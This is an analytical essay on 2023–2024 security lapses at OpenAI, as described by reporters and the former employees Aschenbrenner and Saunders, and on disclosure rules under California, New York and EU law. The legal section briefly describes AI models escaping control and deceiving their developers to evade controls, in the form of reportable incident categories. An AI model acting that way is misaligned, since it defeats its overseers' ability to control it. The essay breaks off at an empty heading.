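# Former employees' accounts of security lapses at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

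## The people, the company and the three accounts

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In 2024 three accounts of weak security there became public. The New York Times published the first on 4 July, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran it as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The story reported that early in 2023 an intruder got into the company's internal messaging and copied details of its technology, and that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the police. OpenAI did not deny the break-in, and its spokesperson said the company had "addressed" it and told the board. The second account came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that a memo he had written about foreign espionage was a major reason why OpenAI fired him. OpenAI's stated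 reason was a leak, and its spokesperson said that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". The third came from another former employee, William Saunders (2024), who told a Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI does not appear to have answered that claim directly. Its closest reply was a statement in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report of November 2026, that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. That statement describes OpenAI's practices in 2026, after Saunders had left.

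### The two former employees

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia at 19 and then worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed in November 2022. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) follows him from there to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to study how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The Times described him as a technical program manager and Reuters described him as a researcher. Neither title put him in charge of security, but he could observe OpenAI's defences from the inside. He is a much better source on the memo, because he is one of the few people who know what he wrote, whom he sent it to and what the company's managers and lawyers said to him afterwards.

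He also has a stake in whether people believe his account. Two months after his dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon AI would match human ability and what the United States would lose by falling behind. He launched an investment fund based on the same thesis, and by October 2025, Goldman reports, it managed more than $1.5 billion. But he told Patel that he had turned down OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

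Saunders had more technical experience. *William Saunders*, his profile page at METR, which tests AI models, lists a master's degree in computer science and earlier jobs at Google and the research group Ought. He spent three years at OpenAI as a "member of technical staff" on the Alignment team, which later became Superalignment. He wrote in *William S's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that he ended up managing four people who tried to work out what goes on inside language models. He resigned on 15 February 2024. He told the Senate that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

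Research of that kind generally requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Saunders was well placed to know what an ordinary engineer's account could access. He was probably in a weaker position to know what monitoring backed up the controls, and whether an alarm would have gone off partway through a theft. His direct knowledge also ends in February 2024, seven months before he testified.

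### What an AI company has to steal

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, and they can leak through a document or a conversation. Source code is the software that the company's engineers write to train, test and run its models. Customer data covers account records and whatever people type into ChatGPT.

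An intruder can steal one of these without getting the others. Suppose an engineer mentions in a chat channel that a small change to the training recipe cuts the computing bill by a tenth. An intruder who reads the channel can use that change to train his own model, if he has the chips. He still cannot run GPT-4, because the channel does not contain the weights, and he has learned nothing about any customer. A thief who copies the weights instead gets a working GPT-4 but may not know how to build a better one.

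Later events at OpenAI show the same separation. Five people told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that this repository holds neither all of its code nor the model weights. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository. If OpenAI's description is right, this did not give them the weights. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that independent researchers found bugs that exposed employees' messages, and other flaws that would have exposed internal code and ChatGPT users' chat logs.

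The three accounts concern different property. The intruder of 2023 read employees' discussions, which put algorithmic secrets at risk, but the Times's sources said he did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Aschenbrenner's memo covered both model weights and algorithmic secrets. Saunders spoke of stealing the AI systems themselves, which most naturally means the weights. Even if the intruder never got near the weights, that is no reason to doubt Saunders's account, because he was talking about people already inside the company.

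Access control is the set of rules and software that decide which employee or program may read, copy or change something. It can be badly designed, so that too many people have permission, or it can have a flaw that lets people get past it without permission. The complaint about the single code repository is about the first kind of problem. Saunders described the second kind, vulnerabilities that would have let engineers "bypass access controls".

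Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to a company will steal from it or help an outsider do so. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI on behalf of China. In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against a former OpenAI engineer, alleging that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Tighter access control reduces the number of people who could steal a given thing, but it does much less to stop the few whose jobs require them to handle it.

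### The board above the management

Aschenbrenner showed his memo to a couple of board members, and he says OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning for it. Whether the warning was reasonable depends partly on the board's purpose.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the subsidiary as always "governed and controlled by the nonprofit". Outside lawyers read the arrangement similarly. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argue that its design protected the primacy of the nonprofit's charitable purposes, and stress the continuing need for board oversight. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia Law School blog, explains that the nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit's board controlled all the other entities. Outside investors and employees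 who invested agreed to cap their returns and signed an agreement that placed the partnership under that board.

So in 2023 OpenAI's managers answered to the directors. The directors used that power in November, when they removed Sam Altman as chief executive, although he soon returned. A company can still expect its staff to go to their managers first, and Patel put that defence to Aschenbrenner in the interview. But it is hard to see a memo to the board as a disclosure outside the company. Aschenbrenner himself says the leak OpenAI alleged was a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security, separate from the memo, which he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, too late to affect these events.

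### The order of events

Nobody seems to have published the date Aschenbrenner started work, which matters more than any other missing date. OpenAI says it had dealt with the break-in and told the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner says a "major security incident" occurred after he had joined and written his memo. Goldman says he arrived "just months" after FTX's collapse in November 2022, but also that he joined a newly launched team, which OpenAI did not announce until July 2023.

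Aschenbrenner told Patel that he left "right before my cliff", the date on which an employee's first equity vests. Companies commonly set the cliff one year after the start date. If OpenAI did so, he probably started in the spring of 2023, close to the April meeting at which executives told the staff about the break-in. That would be compatible with OpenAI's version, though a passing remark about equity is weak evidence of when he started.

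The day of his dismissal is also uncertain. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported it first, citing one anonymous person. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarised that story on 12 April, so OpenAI had fired him by then. On 17 May, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the resignation of Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) confirms the date of the Senate hearing, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records what the witnesses said.

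| Date | Event | Source of the date | Unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI finishes the main training run of GPT-4 | Patel | Aschenbrenner was citing press reports; month unknown |
| Early 2023 | An intruder copies details from internal messages | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | Day and month unknown |
| April 2023 | Executives tell staff about the break-in | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | Date on which the board heard unknown |
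| 2023 | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Goldman | Month unknown; its order relative to the incident he cites is disputed |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team | OpenAI's announcement | |
| 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the security memo and, after an incident some weeks later, shares it with board members | Patel | Months unknown; which incident he meant is disputed |
| About September 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the brainstorming document | Patel | He said "a couple of months" after the team's announcement |
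| November 2023 | The board removes Altman, who then returns | Patel | |
| 15 February 2024 | Saunders resigns | William S | |
| By 12 April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner | Hemmadi | Exact day unknown |
| 17 May 2024 | Fortune reports Leike's resignation | Goldman and Kahn | |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner gives his account on Patel's podcast | Goldman | |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reports the break-in | Honolulu Star-Advertiser | |
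| 17 September 2024 | Saunders testifies to the Senate subcommittee | Senate Judiciary Committee | |

OpenAI did not finish GPT-4 until 2022, so Saunders' testimony about the model can cover at most the period from then until his resignation.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Very little of the evidence is documentary. The press has reported the memo's title and gist but not its full text. Most of the other evidence consists of people's accounts, some of which deserve more weight than others.

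Saunders' testimony ranks highest of the three accounts. He gave it under his own name and under oath (Hendrix's transcript includes the swearing-in), and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. That is good reason to think he believed what he said, though he could still have been wrong about how a theft would have gone in practice. The other three people on the panel were the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and two former employees of other technology companies, so nobody was there to respond on OpenAI's behalf.

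I would be wrong to expect as much from an interview, even a detailed one.

Aschenbrenner's account to Patel comes next. He names a company and mentions three outside researchers and a warning from human resources, details that people who were there could contradict. But he was talking to a friend, not under oath, about his own firing. The interview is good evidence of what he wrote and what he remembers hearing. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI fired him, because he can only report what the people who made that decision told him.

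Anonymous sources in the press rank lower, since readers cannot weigh the motives of people they cannot identify. The Times's note on anonymous sources, printed with the story by Frenkel and colleagues, requires their information to be newsworthy and credible, so readers must rely on the editors' judgement. The report of the break-in relied on two such sources, and Reuters' report that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT relied on five. More sources help only if they knew the facts independently of one another, and anonymity makes that hard to check.

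A company spokesperson's statement is much stronger evidence when it concedes something than when it defends the company's conduct. OpenAI's July 2024 statement disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the break-in but confirmed that one had happened. Its denial about his dismissal is much weaker evidence, because it establishes only the company's position and the spokesperson offered no documents with it.

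The silence of other former employees is weak evidence either way. Commenters under Saunders' LessWrong post quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen an exit agreement that barred departing staff from ever criticising OpenAI, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. In the spring of 2024, a former colleague who agreed with either man could have lost a great deal of money by saying so.

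## The 2023 break-in: what was taken, and whether there was a second incident

Two anonymous sources told The New York Times that the intruder in early 2023 copied design details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's newest technology. By their account, he took whatever algorithmic secrets employees had posted there. He did not take the model weights, because he never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its AI.

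The Times described its two sources as "familiar with the incident", but they may have known less than that suggests. Executives described the break-in to the whole staff at a meeting, so anyone who attended could have repeated what they heard. The story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser doesn't indicate whether either source worked on the investigation. If neither did, their account of the damage is OpenAI's own account at second hand, and its similarity to what OpenAI's spokespeople later said isn't independent confirmation. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, Kevin Townsend called the breach "relatively insignificant", but added that this assumes it was no worse than the company had told its employees.

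### When the intruder got in

The Times dated the break-in only to "early last year", meaning early 2023. It gave April as the date of the all-hands meeting in San Francisco where OpenAI's executives told their staff. Some outlets that rewrote the story moved the break-in itself to April. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* dates the hack to that month, and The Daily Beast has the intruder reading the forum then. Verdict made a slightly different mistake and wrote that the executives learned of the breach in April. "Early last year" could perhaps include the first days of April, but nothing in the Times story suggests the break-in happened then, and the executives must have known about it before the meeting.

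It is less clear when the board learned of the break-in. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says the company told both staff and the board in April. The Times wrote that executives told employees at the April meeting "and informed its board of directors", so the board could have been told that month or some weeks earlier. OpenAI's answer to Aschenbrenner depends on this date, because the company says it told the board before he joined.

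Readers of some syndicated copies could not have noticed the problem with the dates. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a shorter version of the same story, omits the words about informing the board and the sentence in which OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner arrived. In this version, a hacker breaks in and a worried employee then writes to the board.

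### What OpenAI says he reached

Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) has OpenAI's fullest description of the breach from the week of the story. The company said that it had "identified and fixed" the "underlying security issue", that the intruder was a private individual with no government affiliation, and that the breach had not affected any source code repositories.

There is good evidence that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the flaw. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes an email from a spokesperson that uses almost the same words and adds that OpenAI had told its board and employees so "last year". The evidence that OpenAI made the claim about the repositories is a bit weaker. Business Insider paraphrased it, and SecurityWeek attributed a similar claim to the company without quoting anyone. Business Insider's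 article also wrongly called Aschenbrenner a former member of OpenAI's board. But it's probably a fair report of the company's position, because two outlets attributed the claim to OpenAI and it fits what the Times's sources said.

Even if it is true, it covers only code. The main evidence that the intruder could not reach the weights in 2023 is still the account of the two anonymous people.

In November 2026 the Reuters report carried by NDTV also said that the outsider "took details about its GPT-4 model". OpenAI replied that he had accessed only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The "forum" in the Times story was presumably one or more Slack channels.

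This reply, if accurate, narrows the breach considerably. Slack lets a company open some channels to all staff and restrict others to invited members. The intruder would have seen roughly what a new employee could see on the first day, but not the executives' private messages or the restricted channels, where the most sensitive projects would presumably be discussed. A single ordinary account would have given access to all the open channels, so the intruder may not have needed to get past a second layer of security.

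But the same reply is awkward for OpenAI, because it suggests that the company let design information circulate widely. If Reuters is right that the intruder took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI is right that he got no further than company-wide channels, then every employee could read those details, including recruiters and accountants. In the reply that Reuters printed, OpenAI did not dispute that the details concerned GPT-4.

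Other people described the same habit. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had in the past kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack. The assurance that nobody touched the code repositories says nothing about the part that was on Slack. One of the five agreed with OpenAI that it has since restricted access to sensitive work, though Reuters did not report when it did so. (The wide access to the code itself belongs with Saunders' testimony.)

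Nobody outside the company can say how much the details were worth, because "details about GPT-4" could mean anything from the name of a training run to full instructions for building the model. Some facts of this kind were certainly hard to get. More than a year after the break-in, when Aschenbrenner told Patel how large a cluster had trained GPT-4, he cited a rumour published by SemiAnalysis that put it at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, though he may have known the true number and not disclosed it. A competitor who had read the true number in a chat channel in early 2023 would have known roughly what such a model cost to build, well before the rest of the industry had settled on a guess.

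ITPro reported that the breach is not believed to have exposed any training data, algorithms or results. It gave no source for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the Times, whose sources said that the intruder took details of the technology's design. I think the breach was small compared with a theft of model weights, but its size relative to other thefts of research is unknown.

### One incident or two

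Aschenbrenner told Patel that he first showed his security memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders. He said that "a few weeks later, a major security incident occurred", which prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. He did not describe the incident.

That interview appeared on 4 June 2024, a month before the break-in became public. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, written within a day or so, gives the same order of events and does not connect the incident to any particular breach. Transformer took the order from the interview, so its article doesn't independently confirm it. But the article shows that the order was on the record before the Times story could have influenced anyone's memory.

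The Times then reported that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach on a recent podcast", meaning the break-in of early 2023, but did not explain how it knew which incident he meant. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, also responded as though he meant that break-in. She said the company disputed his description of its security and of this incident in particular, which it had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

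These statements can't all be right. Aschenbrenner was already an employee at the time of the incident if he wrote an internal memo some weeks before it, but not if OpenAI had dealt with the incident before he joined. The Reuters report doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it says only that he shared the memo with board members "later that year", after the hack, which could mean two weeks or six months after it.

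A footnote at the end of the interview transcript says that an item once linked at the words "major security incident" was not the incident Aschenbrenner was referring to. This does not prove that there was a second incident, because the footnote has no date and does not identify the item. If the link was there when the interview first appeared, it cannot have led to a report of the 2023 break-in, because the Times had not yet published one. In that case, Patel's team had linked to some other event by mistake. If someone added the link after 4 July and it led to the Times story, the footnote is a direct denial that the break-in was the incident he meant. Archived copies of the page from June 2024 and from later that summer might show which happened.

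Aschenbrenner may have meant the break-in, in which case someone has the dates wrong. If the mistake is OpenAI's, he must have started work by about March 2023, early enough to write a memo a few weeks before a break-in that executives announced in April. Two details in the interview make this less likely. Someone who started in March 2023 would have passed a one-year equity cliff before the company fired him in April 2024, but Aschenbrenner said he had not reached his. Patel also said, and Aschenbrenner did not correct him, that the Superalignment team "had just started" when Aschenbrenner joined, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. Both points favour OpenAI's date, but neither is conclusive, since cliffs vary and a team can exist for months before its announcement.

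Aschenbrenner may instead have misremembered the order of events when he told the story a year later, though I hesitate to conclude that because the order is the whole point of his anecdote. He says the incident made him take an existing memo to the board, and someone is more likely to forget a date than the reason he went over his managers' heads. Still, people do reorder events when they talk for more than four hours, and he could have arrived after the break-in, heard about it, and only then written the memo and sent it to board members.

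There may have been two incidents: the break-in, which everyone dates to early 2023, and another after Aschenbrenner had joined. If so, his order of events is correct, and so is OpenAI's claim that it dealt with the break-in before he arrived. The Times would have been wrong to connect his podcast remark with the break-in, and Bourgeois would have been answering a complaint he had not made. Her answer is still some evidence against a second incident, because OpenAI was in a position to know which incident he meant. But she was replying to questions from The Times about the break-in, and OpenAI would have had no reason to volunteer a second incident.

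The main reason to doubt that there was a second incident is that nobody has reported what it was. By late 2026 Reuters had spoken to five people about years of security complaints at OpenAI, and it connected the memo reaching the board with the hack that took details about GPT-4. If there had been another major incident in the same year, one of those people would probably have mentioned it. This counts against a second incident but isn't decisive, because the first break-in stayed out of the press for more than a year even though the entire staff knew about it. The "major security incident" could also have been something other than a hack, such as an employee caught copying files or a serious flaw found before anyone used it.

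ITPro and Jackson both quote Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, who thought the break-in was probably not the only incident. He based this on how often state-backed groups attack AI companies. He claimed no knowledge of OpenAI, so his opinion should carry hardly any weight here.

It's also possible that there was only one break-in, and that it came to look much worse weeks or months after OpenAI had dealt with it and told the board. Investigators might have found that the intruder had copied more than they first thought. Or nothing may have changed except what Aschenbrenner knew. If he joined after the April meeting, he missed the announcement, and he could have written his memo before a colleague told him about the break-in.

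This reading is consistent with OpenAI's dates, the reports in the Times and Reuters, and Aschenbrenner's sequence of memo, incident and board. It only requires "occurred" to mean something like "came to light", and since the transcript credits an editor, it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single verb. However, no source reports any reassessment. It is also a little odd that a man so worried about espionage could circulate a memo on it among colleagues and managers, soon after the whole company had heard about a break-in, without anyone mentioning the break-in to him.

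| Statement | One incident, misdated | Two incidents | One incident, reassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Patel: the incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo | False, unless OpenAI has the dates wrong | True | True only if "occurred" means "came to light" |
| OpenAI, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser: it dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined | True, unless Aschenbrenner has the order right | True of the break-in, but he meant another incident | True of its first response |
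| The Times, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser: the podcast remark was about the break-in | True | False | True |
| Reuters, in NDTV: he shared the memo later in 2023, after the hack | True | True as a sequence, misleading if the hack was supposed to be the reason | True |
| Footnote, in Patel: the linked item was the wrong incident | True if the link led to some other event | True whatever the link led to | True if the link led to some other event |

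I guess that there was one incident and that Aschenbrenner learned of it, or of how serious it was, some time after it happened, though I wouldn't put the odds much above even. This explanation requires the fewest people to be mistaken, and it fits the one point on which the Times, Reuters and OpenAI's spokesperson, Bourgeois, all agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reuters was writing two years after the Times and may have relied on its account, and Bourgeois was answering a question from the Times.

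Ordinary records would settle most of this. Aschenbrenner's start date would show whether he could have been at OpenAI before the break-in. The date on the memo and the date he sent it to board members would together show when the incident happened or when he heard of it. OpenAI has all three dates, and Aschenbrenner presumably remembers them at least roughly, but neither seems to have published them.

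If there was a second incident, OpenAI has never acknowledged it, and all its assurances about Slack channels, code repositories and a lone private individual concern the other one.

### What is still unknown

Nobody has said publicly how the intruder got in. OpenAI's phrase "underlying issue" could refer to a software bug, a badly configured account or a login that lacked a second check. A bug in another company's product could happen to almost anyone, but protecting an employee account with only a password would have been a basic lapse at a company with OpenAI's ambitions. Without knowing the cause, we can't say whether the break-in supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security or was mostly bad luck.

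We also don't know how long the hacker had access. The Times gave neither the day he got in nor the day OpenAI noticed him, so he could have been reading for an afternoon or for two months. This affects how much we should trust the company's account of what he saw, because investigators need logs covering the whole period to show that he opened only certain channels. OpenAI has not said what logs it had.

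No one has given a figure for how much the hacker copied. The Times and Reuters both wrote of "details". Neither reported whether he took files that employees had attached to their messages, which could hold much more than the messages themselves, or whether he passed anything to anyone else.

The Times reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to a foreign government. Business Insider later described him as a private individual "without government affiliation", which is a stronger claim, because "no known ties" would also be true of a spy whose ties OpenAI hadn't found. No source names him or reports an arrest, and some coverage refers to more than one hacker. OpenAI never reported the break-in to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so as far as the public knows, no outside investigator has checked its conclusion about who he was.

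## Whether OpenAI should have disclosed the break-in

OpenAI told its staff and its board about the break-in, but not law enforcement or the public. If its executives were right that the intruder took no information about customers or partners, OpenAI had no affected customers to notify. No source reports that it notified any customers.

Each of these five groups had a different use for the news. Staff could change their passwords and stop posting design details where the whole company could read them. Directors could ask managers how the intruder got in. The FBI could look for him. Customers, if he had copied their data, could cancel credit cards or warn their own clients. The public, including legislators, could judge how well OpenAI protected its technology. So a good reason not to tell one group may not apply to another.

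Telling the staff about the break-in had drawbacks. The Star reported that the news made some employees fear that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology, and that it "exposed fractures inside the company about the risks of AI". Hundreds of people also had to keep the break-in secret, and the New York Times reported it fifteen months later.

### The executives' reasons

The two anonymous sources who described the break-in to the Times also explained why the executives kept it quiet. OpenAI's own statements repeat parts of this reasoning but not the whole. It runs roughly as follows:

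1. The intruder stole no information about customers or partners.
2. He was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.
3. The break-in was therefore not a threat to national security.
4. OpenAI therefore had no need to tell the FBI or the public.

The Times reported that OpenAI didn't tell the public about the break-in because no customer data was involved, and that it saw no threat to national security because of the intruder's identity. The Times also reported that the company hadn't informed the FBI, but didn't explicitly give a reason. Jackson's summary a few days later said this was because the company saw no such threat. That is the natural way to read the story, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed it, and the company may have had other motives, such as not wanting federal agents to go through its records.

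Even if the first three statements are all true, it doesn't follow that OpenAI had no need to tell the FBI. Breaking into a company's computers and stealing its trade secrets are federal crimes whoever commits them, and the FBI investigates many cases that don't involve spies. A victim generally has no duty to report such a crime, so OpenAI was free to stay quiet, but it didn't need to suspect a foreign agent to report the break-in.

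The intruder's identity was also the part of the argument that OpenAI was least able to check by itself. A company's own logs can show which account an intruder used, what he opened and which internet address he connected from, but that address often belongs to a rented server or a hacked computer. To learn who paid for a server, an investigator usually needs a subpoena or a warrant, and a private company would have to file a lawsuit to get even a subpoena. The FBI can also ask intelligence agencies whether they have seen the same person before. OpenAI did not call the FBI because it knew of no ties between the intruder and a government, but the FBI was much better placed to find such ties.

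A decent reply is that OpenAI may have known who he was. Intruders sometimes identify themselves by demanding money, boasting, or reporting the flaw in the hope of a reward, and security firms can sometimes trace careless ones. OpenAI's later, firmer statement that he had no government affiliation is what one would expect if it knew his name. But OpenAI has not said publicly that it identified him, and if it did know his name, it could easily have given it to the FBI.

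Even if the hacker had no ties to any government when he broke in, he could have formed them afterwards by selling what he took. A hacker who steals for hire may well look like a private individual to the company he robs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no competitor matched it for months, so a seller could probably have got more for notes on how it was built that spring than at any later time.

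In OpenAI's defence, nobody has reported a sale, and design notes are hard to sell because a buyer can't easily check them before paying and needs thousands of chips and a skilled team to make much use of them. A public announcement wouldn't have prevented a sale and might have alerted potential buyers. The possibility of a sale is therefore a much better argument for telling the FBI, which could have watched for one or arrested the hacker, than for telling the public.

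The executives could also have argued that nothing OpenAI had in 2023 was dangerous enough for its theft to threaten national security. The Times reported some support for that view a year later, citing studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the paper that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands, though she thought it might help "a bad actor down the road". Both companies had an interest in that conclusion. This defence is better than the one the executives reportedly used, because it doesn't depend on knowing who the intruder was. But notes on GPT-4 might also help a rival build later, more capable models.

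### Whether the public had a claim to know

OpenAI had a good reason not to alarm customers about the break-in, since it exposed no customer data. The company seems to have decided whether to disclose incidents based on whether they harmed customers. When a ChatGPT bug in March 2023 showed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details to other users, OpenAI published an explanation within days.

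But the public had other reasons to care. On 16 May 2023, about a month after the staff meeting, Sam Altman testified about AI regulation to the Senate subcommittee that later heard William Saunders. AI companies' ability to protect their technology from theft was relevant to that subject, but the senators could not have learned from any public source that someone had just stolen from OpenAI. Businesses deciding whether to trust OpenAI with confidential documents would also want to know about a recent break-in, even if it exposed no documents.

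The best argument for silence is that publicity helps attackers. Other hackers learn from an announcement that the company is worth trying, and perhaps what kind of weakness to look for. The intruder also learns how much the investigators know. California's lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which exempts AI companies' incident reports from the state's public records law. They found that information in such reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

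This argument is strong only until the company fixes the flaw. OpenAI says it did, so at some point in 2023 it could have published a few sentences without technical detail and revealed very little. The argument also applies only to public disclosure. Other hackers learn nothing from a confidential call to the FBI, and the California lawmakers who worried about publicity still required companies to report some incidents to the state. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for saying nothing in public while it investigated, but a poor one for not calling the FBI, even if it was right about the intruder.

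### What the law required in 2023

Judging by the public facts, OpenAI's silence was legal. California's breach-notification statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, required a business to notify California residents when an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted personal information. The statute defined personal information as a name combined with something like a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, medical information or a bank card number with its access code, or a username or email address together with the password to an online account. Notes on how to train a language model don't meet that definition.

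The statute, though, protects residents whether or not they are customers, so the executives' reported reason doesn't quite match the legal test. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and people sometimes paste passwords into chat channels. If the intruder copied a message containing a California engineer's own login and password for a website, OpenAI would have owed her a notice. An announcement at a meeting would probably not have been enough, because the statute generally requires written or electronic notice. There is no evidence that the intruder copied such a message.

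Securities rules didn't apply either, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies didn't have to comply until December 2023, months after OpenAI's staff meeting.

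The test for listed companies suits the break-in better than the other test. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had to decide whether the loss of design details mattered to its shareholders. Trade secrets can matter a great deal to shareholders, but OpenAI might still have decided that these details did not.

### The same facts under newer laws

Lawmakers have since written incident-reporting rules specifically for AI companies. Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a large enough model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

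The definition of such an incident has four parts. The one closest to the 2023 break-in covers unauthorised access to, or copying of, "the model weights of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury". Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A third covers a model that escapes control and kills or injures someone. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

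The theft of design discussions is not among the four kinds of incident that companies must report under SB 53. More surprisingly, OpenAI would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights until the theft led to harm, although a deceptive model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

GPT-4 was probably too small to fall under SB 53 in any case, since the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. GPT-4 was rumoured to have been trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, or 7.8 × 10^18 for the whole cluster. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of the peak, and according to the same rumour, the run lasted a little over three months, or about 8 million seconds. The total comes to roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Unless OpenAI had already started or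 planned a much larger model, it would not have counted as a "frontier developer" in early 2023, and it would not have had to report even a theft of GPT-4's weights that led to deaths.

New York's RAISE Act will add little. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed in October 2026. The New York State Senate's text uses California's wording on weights, including the requirement of death or bodily injury, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the size threshold is also the same. New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably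 believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

An earlier version from the New York State Senate went further. It covered theft of weights and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" without requiring an injury, so long as the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A lawyer could have argued that an outsider reading a leading AI company's design discussions was evidence of such a failure, but would have struggled to show the increased risk.

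The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to covering a break-in itself. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and they have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the copying of model weights. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so GPT-4 would probably have qualified. But the reporting duty covers incidents that involve the company's model, and an intruder reading chat messages about a model is not obviously such an incident. A cautious company might report the break-in anyway, but one that preferred not to could cite the code's wording.

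| Rule | What a company must report | Time to report | Stolen weights, no injury | Stolen design discussions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Access to or copying of weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | No | No |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the copying of weights | 5 days | Yes | Unclear, probably not |

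The American laws omit algorithmic secrets elsewhere too. Both states require the largest developers to publicly describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft, but neither requires the same for research notes or design documents.

Even a reportable incident would not become public under the American laws. California and New York both exempt the reports from public disclosure and plan to publish only anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York a year later. California's officials may pass a report to the federal government, so if such a law had applied to the 2023 break-in, the FBI might have learned of it without the public finding out.

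### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

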